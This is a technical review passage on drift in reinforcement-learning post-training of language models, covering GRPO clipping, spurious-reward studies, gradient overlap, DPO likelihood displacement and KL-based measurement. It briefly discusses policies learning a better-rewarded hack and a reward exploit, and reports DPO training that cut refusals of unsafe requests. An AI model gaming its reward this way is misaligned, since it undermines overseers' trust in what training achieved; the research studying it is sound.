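Geodesic ran its three-action model from a start that gives the two equally good actions the same probability. The simulation used RLOO, which amounts to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation when each batch is used for only one update. Final policies varied widely between runs, and varied more with smaller batches, larger steps and fewer updates. This is because a given amount of training with step size η takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, and each step adds noise with variance proportional to η²/n, where n is the batch size. The total variance is therefore proportional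 to η/n.

Noise can also override a difference in reward for a while. In Geodesic's model of a faithful method and a better-rewarded hack, training with the exact gradient leads from some starting points to the faithful method within the simulated number of steps. With small batches, a few runs from the same starting points sample the hack early and learn it.

### Correct answers that never appear

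An answer with probability p is missing from a group of n samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability of the answer | Missing from 16 samples | Missing from 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 94% |

In language-model training, a rare answer often has few chances to be sampled. In their main experiments, Lochab and colleagues drew eight answers per question in each of two passes through the training set, for a total of 16. A correct answer whose probability stays at 0.01 then has an 85% chance of never being drawn, and so of contributing nothing during the run.

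An answer outside the sample does not always lose probability. They argue that it must, because the softmax redistributes mass towards the answers that training pushes up. But in the harder version of the running example, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.92, and the group contains one A and 15 Cs. The update raises A and lowers C. Because C is so common, its fall frees more probability than A gains, and B rises from 0.030 to 0.032 without appearing in the group. The odds of A against B still rise from 1.67 to 1.77. A correct answer missing from the sample always loses odds against the correct answers that training pushes up, but it loses probability only when those answers gain more than the wrong ones lose.

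Missing samples do not change the average update either. A rare correct answer gets no push in most groups and a large one in the few groups that include it, and these average to the exact gradient. However, they make outcomes vary more between runs, so the answer's probability falls in most runs and rises sharply in a few. The more common answer then benefits from both the feedback and the typical draw, which leaves out the rare answer.

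Rarity also slows learning when there is no sampling noise. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies softmax policies with effectively unlimited samples and a single best answer that starts at a small probability x. When the training data always come from the current policy, learning can stay near worse answers for a number of steps that grows at least as fast as (1/x)^(n−1), where n is the number of answers. Drawing the data from a frozen copy of the policy for about 1/x steps at a time shortens this to the order of (1/x)·ln(1/x). With three answers and x = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the number of steps falls from about 10,000 to about 460.

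Each stage of their method trains the policy to match a reward-tilted reference, which is the frozen copy's probabilities multiplied by the rewards. If a stage runs long enough to reach this target, the equally good answers A and B keep their odds relative to each other. With limited samples, however, a stage can match only the answers the frozen copy happens to produce.

### Random rewards on language models

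Shao, Li and colleagues (June 2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that coin-flip rewards could make a language model much better at mathematics. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, on a large set of maths questions. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. After 300 steps, its accuracy had risen by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers.

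Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points whether the probability of a reward was 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001, though at different speeds. It did not change when the probability was zero, because every advantage was then zero.

The researchers traced part of the gain to a habit they call code reasoning. Before training, 65.0% of the model's answers contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it wrote its own guess at the output. Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%, which took the odds of code to plain words from under 2:1 to almost 22:1. A coin flip gives no reason to prefer either, so the whole change counts as drift by the definition used here.

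Answers with code reasoning were also more accurate (60.9%) than those without (28.0%). (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) To test whether code caused the difference, Shao and colleagues forced the model to begin its answers with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, and accuracy rose by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

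More frequent use of code cannot account for the entire improvement. After 150 steps of random rewards, 82% of the answers used code and accuracy was 65.0%, a gain of about 16 points. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, the shift towards code would have added only about 6 points. Writing with less repetition, another habit mentioned in the paper, may also have helped.

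Sampling noise explains why the policy moved, but not why it moved towards code at several reward probabilities. A consistent direction requires a bias somewhere in the algorithm. The model's accuracy doesn't explain the direction. A model that is usually right will receive most of its random rewards for right answers, but Shao and colleagues point out that most of its unrewarded answers are also right, so the two groups cancel after GRPO subtracts the average reward.

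### How clipping can favour likely tokens

Their candidate is clipping, a rule that GRPO takes from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). To save computation, many training set-ups sample a batch of answers once and then make several gradient steps on it. As the policy moves away from the version that produced the batch, the samples become a less reliable guide. Clipping limits the damage. For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the batch, and let a be the advantage of the answer it belongs to. The algorithm maximises

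min( ρ·a, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·a ),

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range by the nearest limit and ε is often 0.2. When a is positive, the gradient disappears once ρ exceeds 1.2. When a is negative, it disappears once ρ falls below 0.8.

On the first gradient step, every ρ is 1, so clipping has no effect, and random advantages cancel on average. The asymmetry starts with the second step. Suppose the model chooses between a common token with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1, and updates on other samples then shift the rare token's logit by 0.22, up or down with equal chance.

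If the rare token's probability went up, it is now 0.122 and the ratio is 1.22, which is over the limit. Samples of the token with a positive advantage then have no effect, while those with a negative advantage still push its probability down. If the probability went down, it is now 0.082 and the ratio is 0.82, which is within the limits, so the positive and negative advantages cancel as usual. On average over the two cases, the rare token's probability is pushed down. The common token's ratio is 0.98 or 1.02, far from either limit. A token with a probability above about 0.83 cannot reach the upper limit, because 1.2 times its probability would exceed 1.

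With larger shifts, the rare token can cross either limit. Below the lower limit the average push is upwards, but the gradient is larger when the token has become more probable. For shifts of 0.3 either way, the downward push is about 1.6 times as strong as the upward one, so the common token still gains probability.

Clipping therefore favours whatever the model already tends to do, right or wrong. This would help Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose more common way of answering is also its more accurate one, but not OLMo2-7B-SFT, an instruction-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98.0% of its answers, and 21.0% of those were correct, compared with 40.0% of its answers in plain words.

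Shao and colleagues tested the idea by removing clipping in three ways. They switched it off in one, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that each batch supported a single gradient step, which keeps every ratio at 1. Code reasoning and accuracy rose together when clipping was on. The runs without clipping showed no robust gain over about 650 steps, but results varied strongly with the random seed, and some of these runs also reached high accuracy. In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they present clipping bias as the explanation, a firmer claim than those unstable runs support.

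### Does clipping explain the gains?

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues replied in 2025 by comparing algorithms. They reasoned that if random rewards make the true gradient zero, an algorithm that estimates this gradient without bias should leave performance flat. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B models on a standard maths dataset with RLOO, REBEL (a generalisation of the natural policy gradient), PPO and GRPO. Under random rewards, accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL. It changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, and GRPO improved the model with one seed but made it worse with another.

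The next experiment involved no language, only a choice between two equally good options. GRPO favoured the option that was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient showed no such tendency. This is good evidence that GRPO is inherently biased towards likely answers.

Oertell and colleagues name two possible causes, clipping and the normalisation of the advantages. Normalisation alone cannot produce the preference if both answers draw their rewards from the same distribution. The rewards are then equally likely to push the update in either direction, whether or not the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, so the average update is zero and clipping is the remaining candidate. Their flat accuracy curves do not show that the policy stayed the same, because even an unbiased algorithm has sampling noise, and a policy can shift between two styles of answer without a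 visible change in its score.

The opposite results for different seeds are hard to reconcile with the clipping account. A bias strong enough to raise accuracy by 20 points should do so fairly reliably. *Spurious Rewards* shows gains at four reward probabilities, but Oertell and colleagues saw accuracy rise in some GRPO runs and fall in others. Perhaps the bias is real but no larger than the noise in a single run.

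*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects clipping as the cause. On its account, clipped training under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy.

Its own explanation is that an accurate model produces few wrong answers that a coin flip could reward by mistake, so random rewards do it less harm. This is consistent with the variance formula above, which gives little noise between right and wrong answers when nearly all are right. But neither the reduced harm nor the formula explains a large average improvement.

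Variety among correct answers can fall without clipping, whatever role clipping plays in the random-reward runs. Lochab and colleagues made one gradient update per batch in their language-model training, which keeps the ratios at 1, so clipping never took effect.

### Leaked benchmark questions

The benchmark, rather than the algorithm, may explain the higher scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that benchmark questions leaked into the Qwen models' training data. Reinforcement learning with random rewards could then raise scores by bringing out memorised answers, without improving reasoning.

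Some of the evidence in *Spurious Rewards* fits this. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after all the tested models' training data ended, rewards other than the true one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On AIME 2024, random rewards had added 10.2 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also stopped using code when the researchers retold familiar questions as a different story, which suggests that the wording triggers the habit. But its accuracy held up when they changed the numbers in well-known problems, where a model that merely recalled answers would have failed. It may have memorised methods for familiar types of question, which would fall between the two accounts.

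*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the network and identifies layers that, it argues, cause a switch from reasoning to recall. Its test set is weak because it treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. A model that had begun to use a better method would also get such questions right, so the selection assumes part of what the study sets out to show.

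*Exploration vs Exploitation* responds to the claim of contamination by noting that none of its training datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This does not rule out contamination, because the claim is about the test questions, and published source lists can be incomplete.

The baseline is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement should at least beat the untrained model's score with a standard prompt containing a few worked examples. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post from the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4%, almost as much as random rewards did. Much of the gain from random rewards may therefore come from moving the model out of an unusually bad default way of answering. That would still be drift, since the random rewards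 did not favour the change, but it would be poor evidence that the model had learned any mathematics.

### Outside the Qwen models

Shao and colleagues tested ten models. The two OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat under random rewards and improved clearly only with true ones. The Llama models rarely benefited and sometimes got worse. The effect was uneven even within the Qwen family. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to improve only after about 100 steps and gained just 4.9 points on AMC, another set of competition problems.

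Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found large gains from random rewards in an earlier version of OLMo-2 7B. They trained saved versions of the model for 500 steps each on synthetic arithmetic problems, which cannot have leaked into its training data. The version from the end of pre-training, the long first phase of learning from web text, started at 2.5% accuracy. True rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by 4.3. The next phase, mid-training, uses a smaller selection of better and more task-focused text. A version saved shortly after mid-training began started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised this by 26.8 points on average.

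Four of the eight runs produced that average, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. The mean change also varied widely across twelve versions from mid-training, from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and exceeded 10 points in only three. This helps explain why Shao and colleagues found no such effect in the released model.

Noise alone could produce an average gain of this size. Suppose that accuracy depends on a single choice between a good and a bad way of working, and that sampling noise shifts the log-odds of that choice by 3 in a random direction. Starting from 13.5%, half of the runs would rise to about 76% and half would fall to about 1%. The mean gain would be 25 points without any bias, because accuracy has much more room to rise than to fall. From 49.4%, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B started, the same noise would average out to almost nothing, so a consistent gain there requires a bias. This calculation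 does not explain the result for the version from the end of pre-training, for which it predicts a gain of about 15 points. That version may have had no good way of working that noise could make more likely.

To examine this difference between versions directly, Mao and colleagues recorded answers from both, attached random rewards, and trained both on the same recorded answers, with 16 runs for each combination. On answers from the earlier version, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. On answers from the later version, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The same number of wrong answers were rewarded by chance for both, so the account in *Exploration vs Exploitation* cannot explain the gap. How far a given set of random updates moves the network depends on something in the network's own state.

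The best individual runs in the study show larger gains than these averages, with one going from 13.5% to 80.0%. The mean is the fairer measure of what random rewards do, because picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers. Selecting among finished runs therefore adds information about correctness, which the paper proves the coin flips don't carry.

A last experiment replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs on another mid-training version of OLMo-2. When the instruction was gibberish too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Mao and colleagues report the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. No training prompt in these runs contained an answerable question, so the updates must have changed the model's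 behaviour on prompts it never saw in training.

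## How can training on one answer change the probability of another?

In the three-answer example, each answer has its own logit, so an update on that prompt cannot affect any other prompt. In a language model, all answers depend on the same weights, which is how Mao and colleagues could change a model's answers to real maths problems by training it on random tokens. Shared weights also link answers to the same prompt, so a correct answer can lose probability because it resembles a wrong one.

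### The gradient-overlap formula

Let θ stand for all the network's parameters. The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) lists how fast the log-probability of answer y to prompt x rises as each parameter increases. A policy-gradient update on sampled answers yᵢ to prompts xᵢ, with advantages αᵢ and step size η, changes the parameters by

Δθ = η · Σ αᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ).

To find the effect on any answer y, sampled or not, multiply each parameter's change by the matching entry of that answer's gradient and add up the products:

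Δ log π(y|x) ≈ η · Σ αᵢ · ⟨ ∇ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ), ∇ log π(y|x) ⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product of two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) prove the formula for one sampled answer, with an error of order η². *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) derives a version for single tokens.

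The step size scales the whole change. Each advantage determines whether the update raises or lowers the probability of its sampled answer, and how strongly. The inner product, or overlap, determines how much that update also affects y. It is positive if the parameter changes that make the sampled answer more likely also make y more likely, and negative if they make y less likely. An answer's overlap with itself is never negative, so reinforcing an answer raises its own probability unless other samples in the batch counteract it. The formula does not include the reward of y, so y's probability can change even if y is never scored.

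Suppose a parameter v adds to the logit of A on the scored prompt and to the logit of an answer D on an unscored one. It might represent a habit of style, which could spread this way from one personality a model plays to another. D starts with a probability of 0.30. The model samples A, which has a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of 0.2. Raising v increases log π(A) at the rate 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a step of size 1 raises v by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The log-probability of D increases with v at the rate 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so it rises by about 0.07. D's probability goes from 0.30 to about 0.32, and the whole change is drift because the unscored prompt has no reward.

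Overlap also alters the odds between A and B. Suppose a parameter s adds to the logits of both B and C, perhaps because the valid proof B and the flawed proof C open with the same construction. An exact softmax step changes the three separate logits by 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16, as before, and changes s by 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.10, so the total logit changes are 0.10, −0.04 and −0.26. B's probability falls from 0.300 to 0.290 although B is correct, and the odds of A to B rise from 1.67 to 1.92, compared with 1.735 without the shared parameter. If A shares the construction with C instead, the odds fall to 1.63. With separate logits, the exact softmax gradient never lowers the odds of a likelier correct answer to a less likely correct one.

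*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) splits the sum into a part from the prompt itself and a part from all other prompts. As a control, the paper uses a policy with separate parameters for each prompt, which has only the first part. The part from other prompts can help or hurt. For a reward exploit that works on only some prompts, 13% of the overlaps measured in the base models were negative.

### Likelihood displacement in preference optimisation

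Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without sampling new answers or fitting a reward model. The training loss falls as the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities widens. The gap can widen while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls faster. This effect was first named likelihood displacement in work on DPO.

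A DPO step on one pair has the same form as a policy-gradient step with equal and opposite advantages. If g₊ and g₋ are the gradients of the preferred and the rejected answer, the log-probability of the preferred answer changes in proportion to

|g₊|² − ⟨g₊, g₋⟩.

A small gradient step that raises the log-probability of a preferred answer y₊ relative to a rejected answer y₋ changes log π(y₊), to first order, in proportion to ‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋, where g₊ and g₋ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. If each answer has its own logit, this expression equals 1 − π(y₊) + π(y₋), which is always positive, so the step cannot cause displacement, a fall in the preferred answer's probability. If the answers share parameters, the expression is negative when the overlap g₊·g₋ exceeds ‖g₊‖², which requires g₋ to be longer than g₊.

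Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied a simple case with one training prompt and one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies, then ran DPO on a single random prompt, ten times for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in probability at any point in training, averaged over the runs.

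| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
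| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, is fairly harmless if the model now says "yes" with different capitalization. The serious cases are the pairs of answers with similar meanings, where some of the probability moved to the opposite answer.

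Training on one answer can change the probability of another, probably because the last layer of the network computes all the logits from the same hidden vector, which summarises the text so far. Each token's logit is the inner product of this hidden vector and a fixed-length vector for the token. Training the model to prefer No over Never moves the hidden vector in the direction of the No vector minus the Never vector. Suppose the token vectors have only two entries, one for disagreement and one for how ordinary the reply is: (1, 1) for No, (1, 0) for Never and (−1, 2) for Yes. The difference between No and Never is (0, 1), because the disagreement cancels. Moving the hidden vector three units in this direction raises the logit of No by 3 and that of Yes by 6. If the probabilities of No, Never and Yes start at 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, No falls to 0.46 and Yes rises to 0.54. The loss still decreases,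 because the odds of No to Never rise from 8.5 to about 170.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score called CHES. To compute it, they add up the hidden vectors along each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred answer's sum. This is the gradient condition above with the sign reversed and hidden vectors in place of gradients. They ranked a standard preference dataset by the score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a subset's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost. The number of edits separating the two answers did not predict this loss. The score partly measures answer length, since pairs with a long rejected answer tend to score high.

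The last experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment" tried to make two already cautious models refuse more unsafe requests. Each training pair contained two answers sampled from the model, with refusal preferred to compliance. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out requests. No label favoured compliance over refusal, so the labels don't explain the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented it.

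### Penalised wrong answers in GRPO

GRPO also pushes wrong answers down while it pushes right ones up, and the two often share much of their text. *DaGRPO* (2025) shows that when a token follows the same preceding text in a right and a wrong answer, the net push on it is proportional to the sum of the two advantages, each divided by the length of its answer. Suppose the five answers in the earlier group, four correct with advantages of +0.5 and one wrong with −2, are equally long. A step that all five contain gets a net push of 4 × 0.5 − 2 = 0. A step that the wrong answer shares with only one correct answer gets 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The update makes that step less likely, which by itself lowers the probability of the one correct answer that contains it.

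Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how training on a maths question changes the probability of its right answers in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each of these, they reset the model, made a single GRPO update on that question and recorded the average change in the log-probability of the right answers. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the right answers to a sizeable share of questions became less likely. In two Qwen models, the right answers to many questions gained very little probability.

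When the researchers set the negative advantages to zero, the gains on many of these questions grew several-fold. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, some questions showed the reverse, so penalties can also help right answers. The sizes of these changes are a poor guide to a normal run, because the test used an enlarged learning rate to make the trend visible, according to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that describes the same test. Deng and colleagues' term for the effect, "lazy likelihood displacement", covers small increases as well as falls, so it is a broader category than Razin's.

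The correct answers whose probability rose least tended to belong to questions with nearly correct wrong answers. For example, one question is how many primes below 30 are odd. One wrong answer has the correct list of primes but omits 29 from the odd ones, giving 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of that answer, including the correct steps.

The proposed remedy, NTHR, scores each token of a wrong answer by how strongly its hidden vector overlaps with those in the right answers, weighted by the similarity of the model's prediction errors at the two positions. NTHR reduces the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold, which is based on how strongly the right answers support one another. In the one-update test, removing the penalty from the selected tokens raised the gain on every question shown, while removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly.

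Full training runs give weaker evidence. Average accuracy over five maths benchmarks rose from 41.1% with GRPO to 41.9% with NTHR for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and from 33.9% to 36.3% for Qwen2.5-3B. Almost all of the larger gain comes from about six more correct answers on two small benchmarks, and accuracy fell on two of the larger ones. Dropping all penalties lowered the average for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 1.3 points. Deng and colleagues also averaged over the right answers to each question, so their results don't show how the relative probabilities of those answers changed.

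*BPPO* (2026) appears to contradict them. It compared the gradients of answers to the same prompt and found high similarity between two right or two wrong answers, but low, negative similarity between a right and a wrong one. Negative similarity would mean that penalising wrong answers makes right ones more likely. However, the paper describes the gradients as update directions, and an update includes the advantage, which has opposite signs for right and wrong answers. If the measured gradients included the advantage, text shared by right and wrong answers would produce the negative similarity.

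The condition that the penalised answer must have the larger gradient is consistent with a finding about models that use a search engine. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a question on which the correct attempt is short, made up of likely tokens and uses a single search, while the incorrect one opens with a long stretch of unlikely tokens. Unlikely tokens have larger gradients, and a long answer contributes more of them, so the incorrect attempt dominates the update.

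### Interference between prompts

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the same effect across prompts. They trained three models with GRPO for 500 steps on about 40,000 maths problems, without a KL penalty. Before training, they sampled four answers to each problem from the model, then tracked the log-probabilities of these answers during training. The correct answers among them became less likely overall, and the average effect of an update on them worsened as training went on.

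With batches of 64, training covers a given problem less than once on average, so updates on other problems probably cause most of this decline. But the average log-probability of the reference policy's correct answers can fall even while accuracy rises. In the running example, following the exact softmax gradient until C's probability is 0.001 raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.999, yet this average falls from −0.88 to −0.95 because the drop for B outweighs the gain for A. What Nguyen and colleagues call negative interference may therefore mean that the policy favors fewer correct answers, without becoming less able to solve the problem.

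They connect it to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. On Minerva, a benchmark of technical problems, GRPO had these effects:

| Model | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@256, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8% → 24.0% | 70.7% → 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6% → 29.4% | 66.9% → 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.3% → 15.8% | 49.3% → 50.7% |

All three models became much more reliable on a single attempt. With 256 attempts, both Qwen models solved fewer problems than before, while the Llama model solved slightly more. The interference measure correlates strongly with the fall in pass@128 between saved versions of a model. Some of this correlation follows from how the two are defined, since both the measure and pass@128 fall when correct test answers become rarer.

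The clearest case of drift in the study is a change in answer style. On the training problems, plain-language answers started out more accurate than answers with code, so they were rewarded more often. The model switched from code to plain language on those problems, and also on Minerva, where code had been more accurate. Reward drove the switch on the training problems, but no Minerva answers were rewarded, so the switch there is drift. Shao and colleagues saw the opposite change under random rewards, with the use of code increasing.

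Clipping does little to prevent changes in the probabilities of other answers, because it only constrains updates on tokens in the current batch. Nguyen and colleagues found that the share of tokens outside the clipping range stayed stable on the training batches but grew steadily on the answers they tracked.

Interference can also come from the choice of objective. Training for pass@k multiplies each prompt's gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the chance of a correct answer. With k = 8, this factor is about 5.6 when p is 0.05 and about 0.0001 when p is 0.8. The update therefore comes mostly from hard prompts. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that this can lower pass@1 if the gradients of the hard prompts oppose the overall pass@1 gradient.

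### Coupling under a majority-vote reward

Small overlaps between individual prompts can add up. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) analyses this effect in models trained on rewards computed from their own answers. The model samples several answers to a problem, and each answer that matches the most common one receives a reward of 1, without reference to a correct answer. This differs from training with no reward because the current majority answer is favoured at every step. However, the reward does not require different problems to have the same answer, so a model can receive full reward while answering each problem differently.

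Models sometimes end up giving the same answer to every problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found, as Ding reports, that training was stable on up to 128 problems but consistently failed on 512 or more. An explanation that treats each problem separately cannot account for the effect of the number of problems.

Ding's model has N problems with two possible answers each. The gap between the two logits is zᵢ = uᵢ + λv for problem i, where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all of them and λ is the strength of the coupling. With three samples per problem, the average push on zᵢ is

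F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where p is the probability of the first answer. This moves each problem towards the answer it already prefers. Adding up the effects through both parameters gives

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) · F(zᵢ) + η · λ² · (average of F over all problems).

If the policy favours one answer on half the problems and the other answer equally strongly on the rest, the average push is zero and the policy settles on the answer it already favours for each problem. A small shift common to all problems upsets this balance. For example, gaps of +0.5 and −0.5 produce pushes of +0.058 and −0.058. Raising both gaps by 0.1 changes the pushes to +0.067 and −0.047. Their average is now positive, which moves v further in the same direction. The shift reinforces itself in this way while p is between about 0.21 and 0.79, and the effect reverses outside that range.

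The outcome depends on whether the individual problems settle on their answers before the shared parameter grows large enough to determine them. Each problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, so problems take longer to settle when there are more of them, while the shared parameter grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. In Ding's simulations with λ = 0.1 and initial gaps of ±0.5, the critical number of problems was about 536. Above it, the model's own reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy dropped from 80% to 50%, even though the overlap between problems was only a hundredth as large as each problem's overlap with itself.

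On a single prompt, this reward can only strengthen an existing preference, apart from sampling noise. Coupling between prompts can reverse a preference, and training on hundreds of other prompts can make a prompt's answer probabilities drift. Ordinary rewards may have a similar effect. Ding cites work by Fan and colleagues (2026) in which collapse under labelled rewards spreads between prompts with related meanings, though their analysis covers only one step and one pair of prompts.

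Ding also trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to decide which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. One version, in which no parameter could push all the answers the same way, never collapsed. The collapse returned when Ding added a shared parameter back, and more runs failed as the coupling grew stronger. This is good causal evidence for the mechanism in small networks, but Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

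A bonus for balancing answers across problems stopped the Transformer from giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network settled on another pattern that balanced the two answers but was unrelated to the sums.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula is accurate for small steps, but its errors add up over many updates. If 20 updates each raise the shared parameter v by 0.1, the probability of the unscored answer D rises from 0.30 to 0.76. The formula gives an increase of 0.07 in D's log-probability for the first update, and applying that increase 20 times would give an impossible probability of 1.2. Recomputing the gradients after every step avoids this error, but then measurements from the start of training cannot predict the final probability.

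The formula also assumes plain gradient steps. Adam rescales each parameter separately, so contributions to the overlap that cancel under plain gradient steps need not cancel under Adam. Adam also averages gradients over recent batches, so each update depends partly on answers sampled earlier. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) trained a model on maths and question answering together and found almost no overlap between the two tasks' gradients over the whole network, although maths performance later dropped. Within individual parts of the network, the gradients consistently agreed or conflicted. The paper treats this as only a hint about where the interference lies. Rescaling by an optimiser such as Adam could stop these conflicts from cancelling in the total and so reduce performance.

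Training also changes the features that the overlaps depend on. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* separates the overlap into the similarity of the network's internal features and the similarity of those features' gradients, both of which can change as the weights change. Nguyen and colleagues found that updates affected the tracked answers more as training continued. They take this as a sign that the gradients for different problems became more alike, but larger gradients would have the same effect.

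Ding measured the overlaps in each Transformer before training and used them to predict collapse. The predictions ranked the runs well by risk but underestimated how often they collapsed. In one network, almost no problem started in the range where the feedback works, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. During training, the overlaps that protect against collapse weakened quickly in some networks, and in others a problem's overlap with itself grew by as much as a hundredfold. The network with the 17 collapses showed little of either change, so its collapses must have another cause.

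## How is the drift measured?

To measure drift, researchers separate the changes in a policy that the reward explains from those it doesn't. In an example small enough to list every answer, a standard identity for the KL divergence separates the two exactly. Language models have too many possible answers to list, so researchers sample answers, sort them into solution modes and use simpler statistics, each of which misses some kinds of drift.

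### Splitting the KL divergence

Suppose training moves the policy in the running example from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.75, 0.20, 0.05). Accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, and the odds of A to B rise from 1.67 to 3.75. The exact softmax gradient would have raised the odds only to about 2.3 by the time accuracy reached 0.95.

Let ρ be a reward value, P(ρ) the probability that the trained policy's answer earns it, and P₀(ρ) the same probability for the reference. Write π(y|ρ) for an answer's share of the probability in its equal-reward class, which is π(y)/P(ρ). The log-ratio of the two policies then splits in two for every answer:

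ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ) = ln( P(ρ)/P₀(ρ) ) + ln( π(y|ρ)/π₀(y|ρ) ).

Averaging both sides over the trained policy's answers gives

KL(π‖π₀) = KL(P‖P₀) + Σ P(ρ) · KL( π(·|ρ) ‖ π₀(·|ρ) ),

where the sum runs over the reward values. The first term measures how much the distribution of rewards has changed. The second measures how much the shares inside each class have changed. A reward-tilted reference multiplies all answers in a class by the same factor, which leaves their shares alone, so its second term is zero. The converse also holds: if the second term is zero, each probability has changed by the factor P(ρ)/P₀(ρ), which depends only on the reward.

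For the example, the between-class term is

0.95 · ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.20) = 0.094 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A's share of the correct probability has grown from 0.625 to 0.789, so the within-class term is

0.95 · [ 0.789 · ln(0.789/0.625) + 0.211 · ln(0.211/0.375) ] = 0.060 nats.

The total divergence is 0.154 nats, and drift makes up 39% of it. The other 0.094 nats is the divergence of the reward-tilted reference with the same accuracy, which has answer probabilities (0.594, 0.356, 0.05). That 0.094 nats is the minimum divergence for any policy with an accuracy of 0.95.

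*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same split for right-or-wrong rewards, but for KL(π₀‖π), with the two policies swapped. The paper builds a training penalty from the part that concerns correct answers. In a toy task with several correct actions, it also tracks that part during training and compares methods whose final accuracy is close to 0.96. Comparing methods at similar accuracy is good practice because drift under the softmax gradient grows as errors become rarer.

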